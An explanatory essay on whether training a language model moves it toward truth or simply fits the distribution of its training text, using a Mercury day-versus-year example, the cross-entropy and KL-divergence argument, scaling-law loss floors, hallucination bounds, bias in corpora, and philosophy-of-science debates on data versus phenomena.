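# Does training a language model approximate a hidden ideal or fit noisy data?

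## The two readings and what language-model training does

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a huge amount of writing, and later on sample answers and people's ratings, adjusting it in small steps until its probabilities fit that material. The material contains mistakes, from stray slips to widely held misconceptions, and people who study these models disagree about what the finished model approximates. Some think training moves the model toward something the material expresses only imperfectly, such as the truth or the correct rule. Others think training fits the model to the material, including its mistakes.

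A day on Mercury is longer than a year there. The planet circles the sun in 88 Earth days, but it turns so slowly that about 176 Earth days pass between one sunrise and the next. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this claim as a test item because it is true but sounds false. Suppose a corpus contains a hundred passages comparing Mercury's day with its year, and eighty of the writers call the year longer while twenty correctly call the day longer. If a developer trains a model on this corpus as well as anyone could, and then asks which lasts longer, what should the model answer?

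A perfect model of the writers gives "year" a probability of 80 per cent, while a perfect model of Mercury outputs "day". How training works determines which of the two it tends to produce.

### From text to answers

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. That vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens, according to Aboulalaâ (2026) in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token that might come next and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. After "On Mercury, the one that lasts longer is the", a decent model puts nearly all the probability on "year" and "day".

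The scores depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Nobody has to mark the predictions, because each passage already contains the token that came next, though that token may not be the best continuation. The cross-entropy loss measures error as the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. In each gradient step, the training program takes a new small random batch of passages, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss on that batch, and moves the parameter slightly in that direction.

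For the Mercury passages, let *p* be the probability the model gives to "year", ignoring every token except "year" and "day". Each passage that ends in "year" raises that token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, and each passage that ends in "day" lowers it by an amount proportional to *p*. These changes balance when 80(1 − *p*) = 20*p*, so *p* settles at 0.8 regardless of which ending is true.

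But the sum treats the Mercury question as if it had its own parameters. In a real network, training on every passage in the corpus adjusts the same parameters. These passages include tables of planetary rotation and orbits, and textbook exercises that use such figures to calculate the length of a day. Much of the dispute is about the effect of sharing parameters.

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the program repeats the gradient step over a vast body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this stage in unusual detail for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then from 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and finally from another 50 or 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. The team removed duplicates from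 the web text and repeated the better text more often, so the distribution the models learned from was partly the result of the team's choices.

A model at this stage continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. *Seven Perspectives on LLMs* gives an example in which a model responds to a question about a capital city with more capital-city questions. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. Olmo 3's post-training had three parts: more prediction, now of good sample responses; training on pairs of better and worse responses; and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure grades them (by checking a mathematical result, for instance), and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second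 model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

Post-training took about nine days for the larger Olmo 3 model, compared with 47 for everything before it. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training still changes more than the model's manners, because it alters the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge. Lin adds that the pretrained model was never neutral, since its data already carried the norms and omissions of the people who wrote it.

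The trained model still outputs a set of probabilities. To produce text, a sampling program draws one token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the program uses the model's own probabilities, so the Mercury model outputs "year" in about 80 runs out of 100. At 0.5 the program squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises "year" to 94 per cent. Near 0 the output is "year" every time.

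Lowering the temperature has therefore made the model repeat a common error every time. If eighty writers had been right and the other twenty had each made a different mistake, the same setting would have made the model more reliable than the people it learned from. This is why Lin insists on distinguishing the distribution a model has learned from any particular sample of its output. Aboulalaâ reports default temperatures of 1.0 in the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 0.6 in DeepSeek's web product.

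### The two readings at their strongest

The idealist reading holds that training converges toward a target that the data express only imperfectly. The empiricist reading holds that training fits the distribution that produced the data, including both its regularities and its errors. These labels are unrelated to the doctrine that reality is mental or to the philosophy of Locke and Hume, and the people quoted below do not apply them to themselves.

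The case for the idealist reading starts from the difficulty of predicting text. A network cannot store every phrase that people might write, so it does better to represent what the phrases are about. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". On this reading, errors should be harder to learn than facts. A network can relate the true length of Mercury's day to the planet's rotation, its orbit and the rest of astronomy, but it has to learn a slip of the pen as an isolated exception.

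A language model could also learn to separate true statements from false ones without anybody labelling them. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studies a toy world in which every subject has exactly one correct attribute, and each training text makes two statements pairing a subject with an attribute. Random substitutions corrupt a small fraction of the statements, and a text whose first statement is true is more likely to have a true second one. A model can therefore predict the second statement better if it infers from the first whether the text is reliable. Because this lowers its loss, ordinary prediction training favours an internal representation, a vector computed from the input, that separates true from false. Real writing plausibly has the same pattern, since careful authors tend to be careful throughout.

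In the strong form of the empiricist reading, models learn facts, grammar and working methods of arithmetic because these help to predict the source, and people's habitual errors help in the same way. Critics sometimes misread this as a claim that models copy and paste. Aboulalaâ argues that no term in the training objective refers to the world, and that a high probability means a sentence is typical, not that it is correct. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) defines an "ideal estimator" as one that completely recovers the distribution behind the data. In the Mercury case, if the hundred passages are representative, such an estimator gives the wrong answer 80 per cent of the time.

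Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Patel (*Richard Sutton*, 2025) that language models can predict what a person would say but have no ground truth about what will happen. jbetker, an OpenAI employee, holds that the dataset alone determines a model's behaviour (*The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, 2023).

An empiricist can even accept the toy world with its streaks of truth. A model that can tell reliable texts from unreliable ones will continue the unreliable ones unreliably, because good prediction requires it. This mechanism leaves open whether a bare question about Mercury resembles the reliable texts or the unreliable ones.

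*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning is closer to pretraining than it seems, even though the model no longer imitates a fixed text. For suitable forms of reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, each update amounts to fitting the model to the distribution of its own successful answers, with the same kind of loss as in pretraining. The empiricist description therefore applies to this kind of post-training too. It is less worrying here if the checker that decides what counts as success is sound, because the distribution then contains only correct answers and fitting it faithfully is no obstacle to the truth.

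### What the ideal might be

The disagreement is hard to pin down until both sides specify which ideal they have in mind. At least four candidates are in play.

One is the source distribution, the process that produced the sample, including its habitual errors and biases. The eighty-to-twenty split is only the empirical distribution, the frequencies in the training sample. Over many more passages, the same population of writers might get Mercury wrong 74 times in a hundred. A model that landed on 74 would have reached an ideal that its data reflected imperfectly, though that ideal would still include the popular error. Few empiricists would object to this account, since it describes ordinary statistical estimation and a model has to go beyond the sample somehow. Aboulalaâ points out that the empirical distribution alone gives every new sentence a probability of zero.

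Sutskever has a different ideal in mind, the structure of the world behind the text. The patterns in the source can differ from those in the world even when every writer is truthful. Wagner and Abend cite the finding that language models lean toward describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a conjecture that separately trained models come to represent the world in similar ways, also concerns this ideal.

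The hidden ideal could also be the correct rule behind faulty examples. Suppose a tenth of the answers in a book of addition exercises are wrong. The rule of addition is not a fact about physical objects, and the book never states it, but it accounts for nine in ten of the answers and extends to sums that nobody has written down. The idealist reading is perhaps strongest here, as long as the wrong answers follow no rule of their own.

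In post-training, the feedback imperfectly reflects what people value. Raters tire, overlook mistakes and may enjoy flattery, and developers hope the model will learn what the raters would have endorsed under better conditions. This is one form of the intended target, the function or distribution that people want the model to have. That target can be unclear even in trivial cases. Wagner and Abend consider a coin biased toward heads. If it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, someone who wants the best single guess wants the model to always answer "heads", while someone who wants the odds wants it to give heads a probability of 60 per cent. A novelist who wants natural prose about coin tosses wants heads to come up as often as it does in such prose, so one set of output probabilities cannot satisfy all three.

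A person may accept one of these ideals and reject another. Sutton says that next-token prediction has no right answer, but that in reinforcement learning the right answer is whatever earns reward. Someone else might expect a model to recover addition from the bad exercise book but doubt that it would recover human values from raters who like flattery. These two views are consistent because slips in addition are mostly independent errors, which differ between sources and so tend to cancel when pooled. A taste for flattery is a shared error that many sources make in the same way, so pooling preserves it.

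### Where the predictions differ

Early experiments partly support both readings. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then compared the probability a model gave the correct solution with the probability it gave all the wrong ones the error generator could have produced, so a model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50 per cent. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59 per cent, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors followed a single consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent, which Krestnikov reads as no preference either way. The nine-point preference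 for correct solutions is real but modest, and these models are very small by current standards.

Wen and colleagues tested saved copies of Olmo 3 from different points in pretraining, and their results are hard to reconcile with steady progress toward an ideal. In one test, the prompt held a few easy sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, followed by a sum whose answer broke the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Performance on claims like the one about Mercury also swung back and forth. Larger models did better, but they showed the same swings on harder tasks. The pretraining loss looked stable throughout, so copies of a model that fit the source about equally well gave opposite answers, which is hard to reconcile with a simple empiricist reading too.

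Sutskever was less optimistic in a later remark about how models generalise, that is, how they behave on inputs they were not trained on. Patel (2025), in *Ilya Sutskever*, quotes him as saying that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the training objectives would lead models to generate errors even if the data contained none, so a false answer is not by itself evidence that a writer made the same mistake.

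The table gives the predictions of each reading in its strong form. Many positions lie in between.

| Point | If the idealist reading is right | If the empiricist reading is right |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | The model discards them and becomes more accurate than its data | They persist at about their rate in the source, though low-temperature sampling can hide them |
| Shared errors | The model overcomes them where the rest of the corpus points to the truth | The model reproduces them as readily as facts |
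| More scale or optimisation | Answers move from the popular toward the correct | The fit to the source improves, popular errors included |
| Different models trained on different data | They converge on the same answers and similar representations | They differ as their data differ |
| Unfamiliar inputs | The underlying rule carries over | Performance falls away with distance from the training data |
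| Typical failures | Gaps where the data are too thin to reveal the target | Fluent, typical statements that happen to be false |

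## What the training loss asks a model to match

A short proof extends the 80 per cent result for the Mercury passages to any source and any number of tokens.

Let *p* be the probability that the source follows a given context with a particular token, and let *q* be the probability the model gives that token. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −log *q* over the tokens the source produces. Since −log *q* equals −log *p* plus log(*p*/*q*), the average splits into two parts:

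cross-entropy loss = average of −log *p* + average of log(*p*/*q*)

The average of −log *p* is the entropy of the source, which measures how unpredictable the source is to someone who knows its probabilities exactly. Entropy does not depend on the model's probabilities, so training cannot change it. The average of log(*p*/*q*) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from source to model, the extra loss from using *q* in place of *p*.

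The KL divergence is never negative because the natural logarithm of a number *z* is at most *z* − 1, with equality only when *z* is 1. Substituting *q*/*p* for *z* and averaging over the source shows that log(*q*/*p*) is at most zero on average, so log(*p*/*q*) is at least zero on average. The divergence is zero only if *q* equals *p* for every token, so only the source distribution has the lowest possible loss.

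The entropy at the last word of the Mercury passages is 0.72 bits, using logarithms to base 2. A model that gives the two words equal probability has a loss of 1 bit. A model that gives the correct answer, "day", a probability of 99 per cent has a loss of 5.3 bits. Raising that probability to 100 per cent would make the loss infinite, because the model would then give zero probability to the word that eighty people wrote.

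Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, extend the argument from one token to whole passages. The probability of a passage is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the KL divergence for passages is the sum of the divergences at each position. If the family of models includes the source's true next-token probabilities, minimising the loss recovers them. Aboulalaâ adds that the loss weights each context by its frequency. Minimising the loss therefore determines the model's predictions only for contexts that occur.

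Real networks also cannot match the source exactly, so training tends toward the available model with the smallest KL divergence from the source. A model that puts 10 per cent of its probability on sentences nobody would write, but is otherwise perfect, loses only 0.15 bits per sentence, while one that gives zero probability to a sentence somebody does write has an infinite loss. An imperfect model therefore does better to allow too many sentences than too few. Aboulalaâ attributes part of language models' tendency to make things up to this asymmetry.

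Changing the score would not help much either. Up to rescaling, the logarithmic loss is the only score that depends solely on the probability given to the actual next token and is best, on average, only when the model's probabilities match the source's. Suppose developers instead scored a model by the plain probability it gave that token. The Mercury model's average score would be 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability it gives "year", and this is highest when *q* is 1. The model would then repeat the majority's mistake every time, since neither score depends on the facts about Mercury.

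### Sample, source and target

The training program has only a sample of text, and a model gets the lowest possible loss on that sample by giving every other passage zero probability. Sharing parameters between contexts works against this, as does showing the model most of its text only once. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, point out that when the text does not run out, the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text. This is because each passage is new to the model when its loss is measured. On average, then, each gradient step lowers the loss on the source of the text, and in this limited sense training fits the source as well as the sample.

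But the developer partly decides what counts as the source. Baptista and colleagues define it as all the text available on Earth, then acknowledge that filtering and rebalancing shift the distribution. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their largest model on 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but only about an eighth of the available computer code. If a developer gave astronomy textbooks enough extra weight in the Mercury corpus, the best-fitting probability of "year" would drop from 80 per cent to 30. The model would be more accurate, but only because someone who already knew which books to trust had changed the distribution it was fitting.

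The intended target is also distinct from the distribution of the training text. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a biased coin, to which I have added invented numbers. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, but people find heads more natural to write about, so 75 per cent of the reports in the corpus mention heads. A model that matches the reports has a loss of 0.81 bits per report. A model that gives the true 60 per cent has a loss of 0.88 bits, so training would move it away from 60 per cent and toward 75.

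If everyone had reported the tosses accurately, the lowest achievable loss would have been 0.97 bits. The biased corpus is easier to predict than an accurate one, so a low loss alone is not evidence that a model is right about coins.

Wagner and Abend match each of the three wishes about the coin with its own combination of training and prompting.

| What the user wants | Probability of "heads" | Loss on the biased reports | Suitable training and prompting |
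|---|---|---|---|
| Text like the text people write | 75% | 0.81 bits | Pretraining, then a plain opening for the model to continue |
| The best single guess | 100% | Infinite | Further training on instructions with good responses, then a question, preferably with a few worked examples |
| The odds of the event | 60% | 0.88 bits | Pretraining and a plain opening if the corpus holds only faithful reports of observed tosses; otherwise instruction training and a request to state the odds |

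Researchers easily confuse predicting the next word with answering a question about it. One experiment that Wagner and Abend discuss compared the words a model predicted after "The keys to the cabinet" with its answers when asked which word was most likely to come next. The experimenters expected identical probabilities and treated the gap as a shortcoming. Wagner and Abend reply that they should have expected a gap. If "are" follows that phrase 70 per cent of the time, a good continuation model gives it a probability of 70 per cent, but a model that answers the question well gives "are" every time.

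Wagner and Abend recommend having the model write the odds out, as in "heads, 60 per cent". Somebody scored on accuracy has a reason to say "heads" when asked for a guess, but no reason to distort the figure when asked for the probability. They acknowledge that models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, but attribute this to what current models know and how well they reason. Their recommendation seems to shift the problem to the training data more than solve it. If a model learns to state odds from examples written by people, the loss is lowest when it reproduces those people's figures, including any bias in them. The method avoids the reporting habit only if the later training data contain better figures, or if the model can work them out.

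The same problem arises with whole populations. Wagner and Abend draw on a survey of American adults to imagine a model that, when asked about the shape of the Earth, answers "round" 80 per cent of the time, "flat" 10 per cent of the time, and "not sure" otherwise. These answers match the respondents well, but the model confidently tells one user in ten that the Earth is flat, and no user learns that opinions differ. They argue that a model with access to the scientific evidence should not give a flat Earth a probability of 10 per cent because a tenth of people believe in it. This is a persuasive argument about what people should want from a model, but it requires a different target, which the cross-entropy loss does not supply.

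### The part of the loss that scale leaves in place

The entropy of the source shows up in practice as a floor under the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest of which had over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their final losses:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The *N* term is the loss from what a network of limited size cannot represent, and the *D* term is the loss from training on a finite sample. Both shrink toward zero as models and datasets grow, while *E* stays constant. The fit put *E* at 1.69 (in natural-logarithm units per token), and Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text. For their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which *E* makes up seven-eighths.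 Ten times as many parameters and training tokens would lower the loss only to about 1.81.

This floor includes every kind of unpredictability in writing, from a novelist's choice of adjective to whether a writer will get a fact wrong. The facts about Mercury are settled, but even a model that represented astronomy perfectly would have an average loss of 0.72 bits at the end of a Mercury passage, because it could not predict which writers would be mistaken.

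However, errors raise the floor only if they are irregular, because the floor measures how hard the writers are to predict rather than how often they are right. If all hundred writers had made the same error, the entropy at that word would be zero and the ideal model would output "year" with certainty.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that conditioning on more text never increases entropy. Suppose the twenty correct writers are all astronomers and their prose shows it. A model that recognizes the difference can predict every ending, which eliminates the 0.72 bits, but it still predicts "year" after a paragraph by anyone else.

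*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that neither scaling nor added context can bring a model's loss below the part of the entropy that comes from people's subjective judgement. It concludes that a firm automating a task that demands a lower loss has to redefine the task so that people keep doing the subjective part.

The split of the loss into entropy and KL divergence is exact, but the figure of 1.69 is less reliable. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already interpreted such fitted constants as entropies, but only on assumptions about what happens with unlimited data and computing power. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a higher floor for diffusion models, which work on a whole passage at once instead of writing it from left to right. The entropy of a body of text doesn't depend on the kind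 of model used, so the fitted number must reflect the method as well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts the losses of much larger training runs poorly, and does worse as the gap in computing power widens.

### Falsehoods from error-free text

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models would state falsehoods even if their training text contained no errors, and it derives a minimum rate of false statements for a pretrained model.

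The derivation begins with calibration. In the weak sense needed here, a model is calibrated if the outputs it gives more than a certain probability are, taken together, as common in real text as in its own output. Cross-entropy training tends to produce this because a model with a large gap between the two could easily reduce its loss. For example, if it gave those outputs too much probability in total, scaling down their probabilities slightly would reduce the loss. OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

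Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a model has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. A calibrated model can't always answer "I don't know", because it has to give dates about as often as the source does. For people whose birthdays it never saw, those dates are guesses.

An estimator due to Alan Turing indicates how often such people will come up. The share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once approximates the probability that the next item will be entirely new. If a fifth of the birthday examples concern people who appear only once, about a fifth of future birthday questions will concern people who never appeared, and the model should give a false date at least about that often. The precise bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent, is:

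error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − calibration gap

*N* is now the number of training examples. If a fifth of the examples are seen only once and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18 per cent with a hundred million examples. With one million examples, it falls below 8 per cent because the correction for sample size is larger.

The theorem assumes that the correct answers are random and independent of one another, that each fact has only one wording, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions. The theorem still allows for a program that makes no errors by looking up answers in a database and otherwise saying "I don't know", though such a program is not calibrated. A model that matched the source perfectly would also make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data. *Why Language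 Models Hallucinate* therefore describes hallucination as inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further.

In this case the source and the truth are the same, so the target is the same under the idealist and empiricist readings. The model misses it because its sample is incomplete.

Later work has supported the prediction but questioned whether calibration explains it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Miao and Kearns, 2026) reports simulations in which changing the amount of novelty in the training set changed the rate of hallucination as an earlier version of the theorem, by Kalai and Vempala, predicts. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within the earlier framework, any model that gives probability to statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not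 it is calibrated. More data will not prevent this as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

Das and Srivastava also acknowledge that their framework counts as a fact any statement that the source has some chance of producing. The result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic. Given enough worked examples, the unseen statement "412 + 95 = 507" is far more likely to be a fact than "412 + 95 = 508", and a model that has learned to add can produce new sums without error. The bound therefore limits what an idealist can hope for where there is no rule to find, but leaves open the more interesting cases where there is one.

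Wagner and Abend argue that a system that estimates how people write should be calibrated to its source, while one asked for its best answer should concentrate its probability on that answer. They consider it a category error to call this concentration a failure of calibration. On their view, then, the calibration that the 2025 theorem assumes need not hold for an assistant, although an assistant that always gives its best guess will still be wrong about birthdays it has never seen.

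### Accurate patterns that people do not want

In the coin example, the text misrepresents the world. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, discusses a harder case, in which the text may be statistically accurate but people still do not want a model to act on it.

Resnik compares three statements about nurses in present-day America: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word "nurse" means. The other two happen to be true, and anyone may use blue clothing as a clue to who is a nurse. But a party guest who assumed a woman in a dress was a nurse because the odds favoured it would be behaving badly. All three patterns show up in a corpus as words that often occur together, such as "nurse" with "hospital" and "nurse" with "she".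 Developers judge a language model by how closely it approximates the distribution of text, so by that measure it should match the stereotype as much as the definition. Resnik concludes that harmful bias is not a bug in these systems.

Resnik doubts that reinforcement learning from human feedback can correct the bias after pretraining, because the raters are few and have biases of their own, and because social norms change. The training objective also penalizes straying from the pretrained model, since without that penalty the text can degenerate into gibberish that scores well. Resnik cites experiments by Hofmann and colleagues in which models trained this way described African Americans in flattering terms when asked directly, yet remained prejudiced against speakers of African American dialect.

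Resnik's claim that models have "no basis" for telling the three kinds of statement apart seems too strong. People often write about stereotypes and object to them, and a model that predicts such writing well has to represent, somehow, which inferences people find offensive. Resnik grants that a model can describe the difference and admits to having no proof that its internal representations lack the distinction, but insists that its answers to direct questions cannot settle the matter. A weaker claim still holds. Even if a model represents the distinction, cross-entropy training does not push the model to use it, except in contexts where the people in the corpus would have done so.

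Other objections concern the premises. Resnik looked for systematic studies of real-world harm caused by biased models and found surprisingly few. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests with hypothetical decisions. The argument also depends on the corpus being huge and largely unselected, and Resnik accepts that carefully chosen text might produce less bias. Resnik answers the objection that people are biased too by saying that a model is a design, which people can change.

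### The ideal that the loss supports

Of the candidate ideals, cross-entropy supports the source distribution. The idealist reading is therefore correct about one thing, but hardly in the way its defenders hope, because the source distribution includes the popular belief about Mercury and the habit of writing "heads".

Minimising the loss moves a model towards the truth, the correct rule or people's considered values only as far as the source of the training text matches them. Developers can improve that match by choosing the text well, so that minimising the same loss brings the model closer to these ideals.

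A model could still end up closer to the truth than its source, because a theorem about the lowest possible loss does not fully determine what a real model will do. Training stops short of the minimum, models with equal losses can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, and low-temperature sampling can remove scattered mistakes while preserving shared misconceptions. But any such improvement would have to come from the pattern of the errors or the learner's inductive bias, not from the loss.

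## What makes one pattern the target and the rest noise

An astronomer reading the Mercury corpus would call the eighty passages that end in "year" mistakes. A sociologist studying popular beliefs about the planets would call the same passages the main result, and might set aside the twenty correct writers as unrepresentative. Which part is noise therefore depends on a standard that the passages alone don't provide. An idealist needs such a standard to say what the data fall short of, and an empiricist needs one to say that a model has reproduced errors as well as regularities.

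Philosophers of science and language were arguing about where such a standard could come from long before anyone trained a large language model.

### Data and phenomena

Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, look for the standard in the world. They distinguish data, the records that instruments and observers produce, from phenomena, the stable features of the world that scientists infer from those records. A thermometer reading of melting lead depends on the lead, but also on the purity of the sample, the workings of the thermometer and how quickly the observer notices the change. Readings of the same sample differ slightly for these reasons, so no theory of metals could explain each one. Chemists average the readings and report a melting point of about 327.5°C. The theory has to explain that figure, even though it may not match any of the readings.

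Averaging gives a good estimate only if the small causes of variation act independently, are about equal in size, push the reading up as often as down, and add together. Averaging cancels errors like these. If a factory had printed every thermometer's scale two degrees too high, the readings would agree with one another just as closely, but their average would be two degrees off. On Bogen and Woodward's account this is still an error, because the correct value is the temperature at which lead actually melts, but nobody could discover the error from the readings.

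Scientists have also made the same error as one another. Bogen and Woodward give the example of N-rays, a nonexistent form of radiation that French physicists reported in the early twentieth century. National pride and the recent discovery of X-rays had made the observers more likely to see it.

One safeguard is to check whether different procedures, producing quite different data, detect the same phenomenon. Bogen and Woodward expect this of a real phenomenon, and they are suspicious of an effect that appears in only one specialised body of data. In 1973, for example, physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, detected weak neutral currents, a type of interaction between subatomic particles, in about 100 of some 290,000 photographs of particle tracks. An American laboratory found the same currents with electronic detectors, in 8 of about 330 records.

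A target pattern can be rare. The pattern the physicists wanted appeared in only a hundred CERN photographs, one in every 2,900. They could identify those photographs because they had studied which other interactions leave similar tracks. A program trained to predict all the photographs would gain very little from predicting those hundred correctly, since they contribute so little to its average loss.

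A large corpus offers something like the variety that Bogen and Woodward ask for. The length of Mercury's day affects tables of rotation, textbook exercises and spacecraft reports, while the popular error probably appears mostly in casual comparisons. A careful reader would give weight to this difference and side with the twenty. Cross-entropy training has no such rule, because it only lowers the loss on each passage, and agreement between unlike sources affects the model only where it improves prediction. Bogen and Woodward give the idealist a coherent target that differs from the data, but their scientists reach it by calibrating instruments and ruling out confounding factors, and the training loss requires neither.

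### One set of readings, three patterns

McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, agrees that scientists look for patterns in data but denies that anything in the world settles which patterns count. Any set of readings is the sum of a regular pattern and a remainder, because the remainder is just whatever is left after subtracting the pattern. McAllister writes this for a wave:

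*F*(*x*) = (*a* sin *ωx* + *b* cos *ωx*) + *R*(*x*)

The part in brackets is a smooth wave, and *R*(*x*) is the difference between the wave and the readings. Any other curve could replace the wave, with a different *R*(*x*).

Suppose six successive readings are 3, 3, 7, 7, 11 and 11. Here are three ways to split them.

| Pattern | What is left over | Prediction for the seventh reading |
|---|---|---|
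| A flat line at 7 | −4, −4, 0, 0, +4, +4 | 7 |
| A line that rises by 2 each time, starting at 2 | +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1 | 14 |
| A staircase that rises by 4 after every second reading | Nothing | 15 |

Each row adds up to the readings exactly. McAllister asks which pattern corresponds to the phenomenon, and considers how Bogen and Woodward might limit the choice. They could accept only a pattern that leaves no noise, but a list of the readings does that, so phenomena would be no different from data. They could require a pattern to be simple or stable, but infinitely many simple patterns fit any data set if one allows enough noise. Limiting the choice to a few patterns requires deciding how much noise to tolerate, and McAllister argues that the data don't determine this. Investigators therefore stipulate which patterns count as phenomena, according to what they want to study. One scientist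 may study how close to constant the melting point of lead is, and another may study how it varies with air pressure.

Woodward compared detecting a phenomenon to fiddling with a faulty radio until one's favourite station comes through. McAllister replies that patterns in data, unlike radio stations, do not come labelled as the thing to look for.

McAllister's other example is the history of astronomy. Aristarchus, Kepler, Newton and Einstein each described a pattern that fits the observed positions of the planets with less noise than the one before, and McAllister sees no grounds for calling any of these patterns the true one. An idealist could use the same history, because Newton's theory explains why Kepler's ellipses are nearly right and where they fail. That looks more like progress towards a true pattern than a series of free choices. But if less noise were all that mattered, the best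 theory would be a list of every observed position, and the best language model would be one that had memorised its training sample.

Cross-entropy training does not require anyone to divide the data into pattern and noise, and nothing in the Mercury model's probabilities marks either "year" or "day" as noise. The division comes later, when someone sets the temperature. A setting near 0 treats everything except the most probable answer as noise, so the temperature is a fairly literal counterpart to McAllister's stipulated threshold.

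However, the three patterns predict different values for the seventh reading. Investigators can choose which pattern to study, but their choice doesn't affect whether the next reading is 7, 14 or 15.

### The causes of a pattern

Apel (2011), in *On the meaning and the epistemological relevance of the notion*, rejects the assumption that phenomena are patterns in data. The astronomers Mayor and Queloz measured the star 51 Pegasi moving toward and away from the Earth, and their measurements followed a regular wave. Their important discovery was the planet whose gravity causes the wave. Pulsation of the star or the rotation of spots on its surface could have produced the same wave, so the astronomers had to rule these out. Other detection methods would have revealed the same planet through different patterns.

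McAllister anticipated an appeal to causes and replied that every pattern has some cause in the world, so having a cause does not set a few patterns apart. This answers the claim that causes pick out a privileged list of patterns, but it does not make whether a planet orbits 51 Pegasi a matter of choice. The same is true of the melting points of lead and paraffin wax. Apel notes that wax has no single melting point, and no investigator can give it one by stipulation.

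Apel allows that the word "phenomenon" depends on context. Scientists apply it to a state of affairs that they have good reason to accept and that can either support a theory or call for an explanation. If what they accept changes, what they call a phenomenon can change too, but the orbit stays the same.

Woodward (2011), in *Data and phenomena*, restated and defended the original distinction between data, which are local records, and phenomena, which are stable features of the world. Norelli, Votsis and Williamson (2025), in *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning*, report that this later version no longer requires phenomena to be unobservable.

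Bogen and Woodward disagree with McAllister partly because they mean different things by "noise". For Bogen and Woodward, noise has causes that a scientist can investigate, such as a sticky thermometer. McAllister means only the arithmetical difference between a pattern and the data, which exists even if nobody made a mistake. Calling the scatter in thermometer readings "error" is more than a stipulation, because the assumption that the errors are independent is a claim about thermometers that tests can show to be false.

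Apel's example supports the idea of hidden targets, but it also shows that a trained model may not find them. A network trained only on the velocity readings could fit the wave perfectly, and its loss would be the same whether a planet or a pulsation caused the wave. If a network did come to represent the planet, it would have to be because of its inductive bias or because it was also trained on data that the two causes affect differently.

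### Real patterns

In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a standard that does not require identifying causes first. According to McAllister's *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026), Dennett had two tests. A real pattern allows a shorter description of the data than a bit-by-bit copy, and it supports better-than-chance predictions about new cases. Dennett accepted that several patterns in the same data, with different amounts of noise, might all pass.

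Language-model training comes close to applying both tests. The cross-entropy loss, measured in bits, is the average length of the text's shortest code under the model's probabilities, and a low loss on new text means the model predicts that text well.

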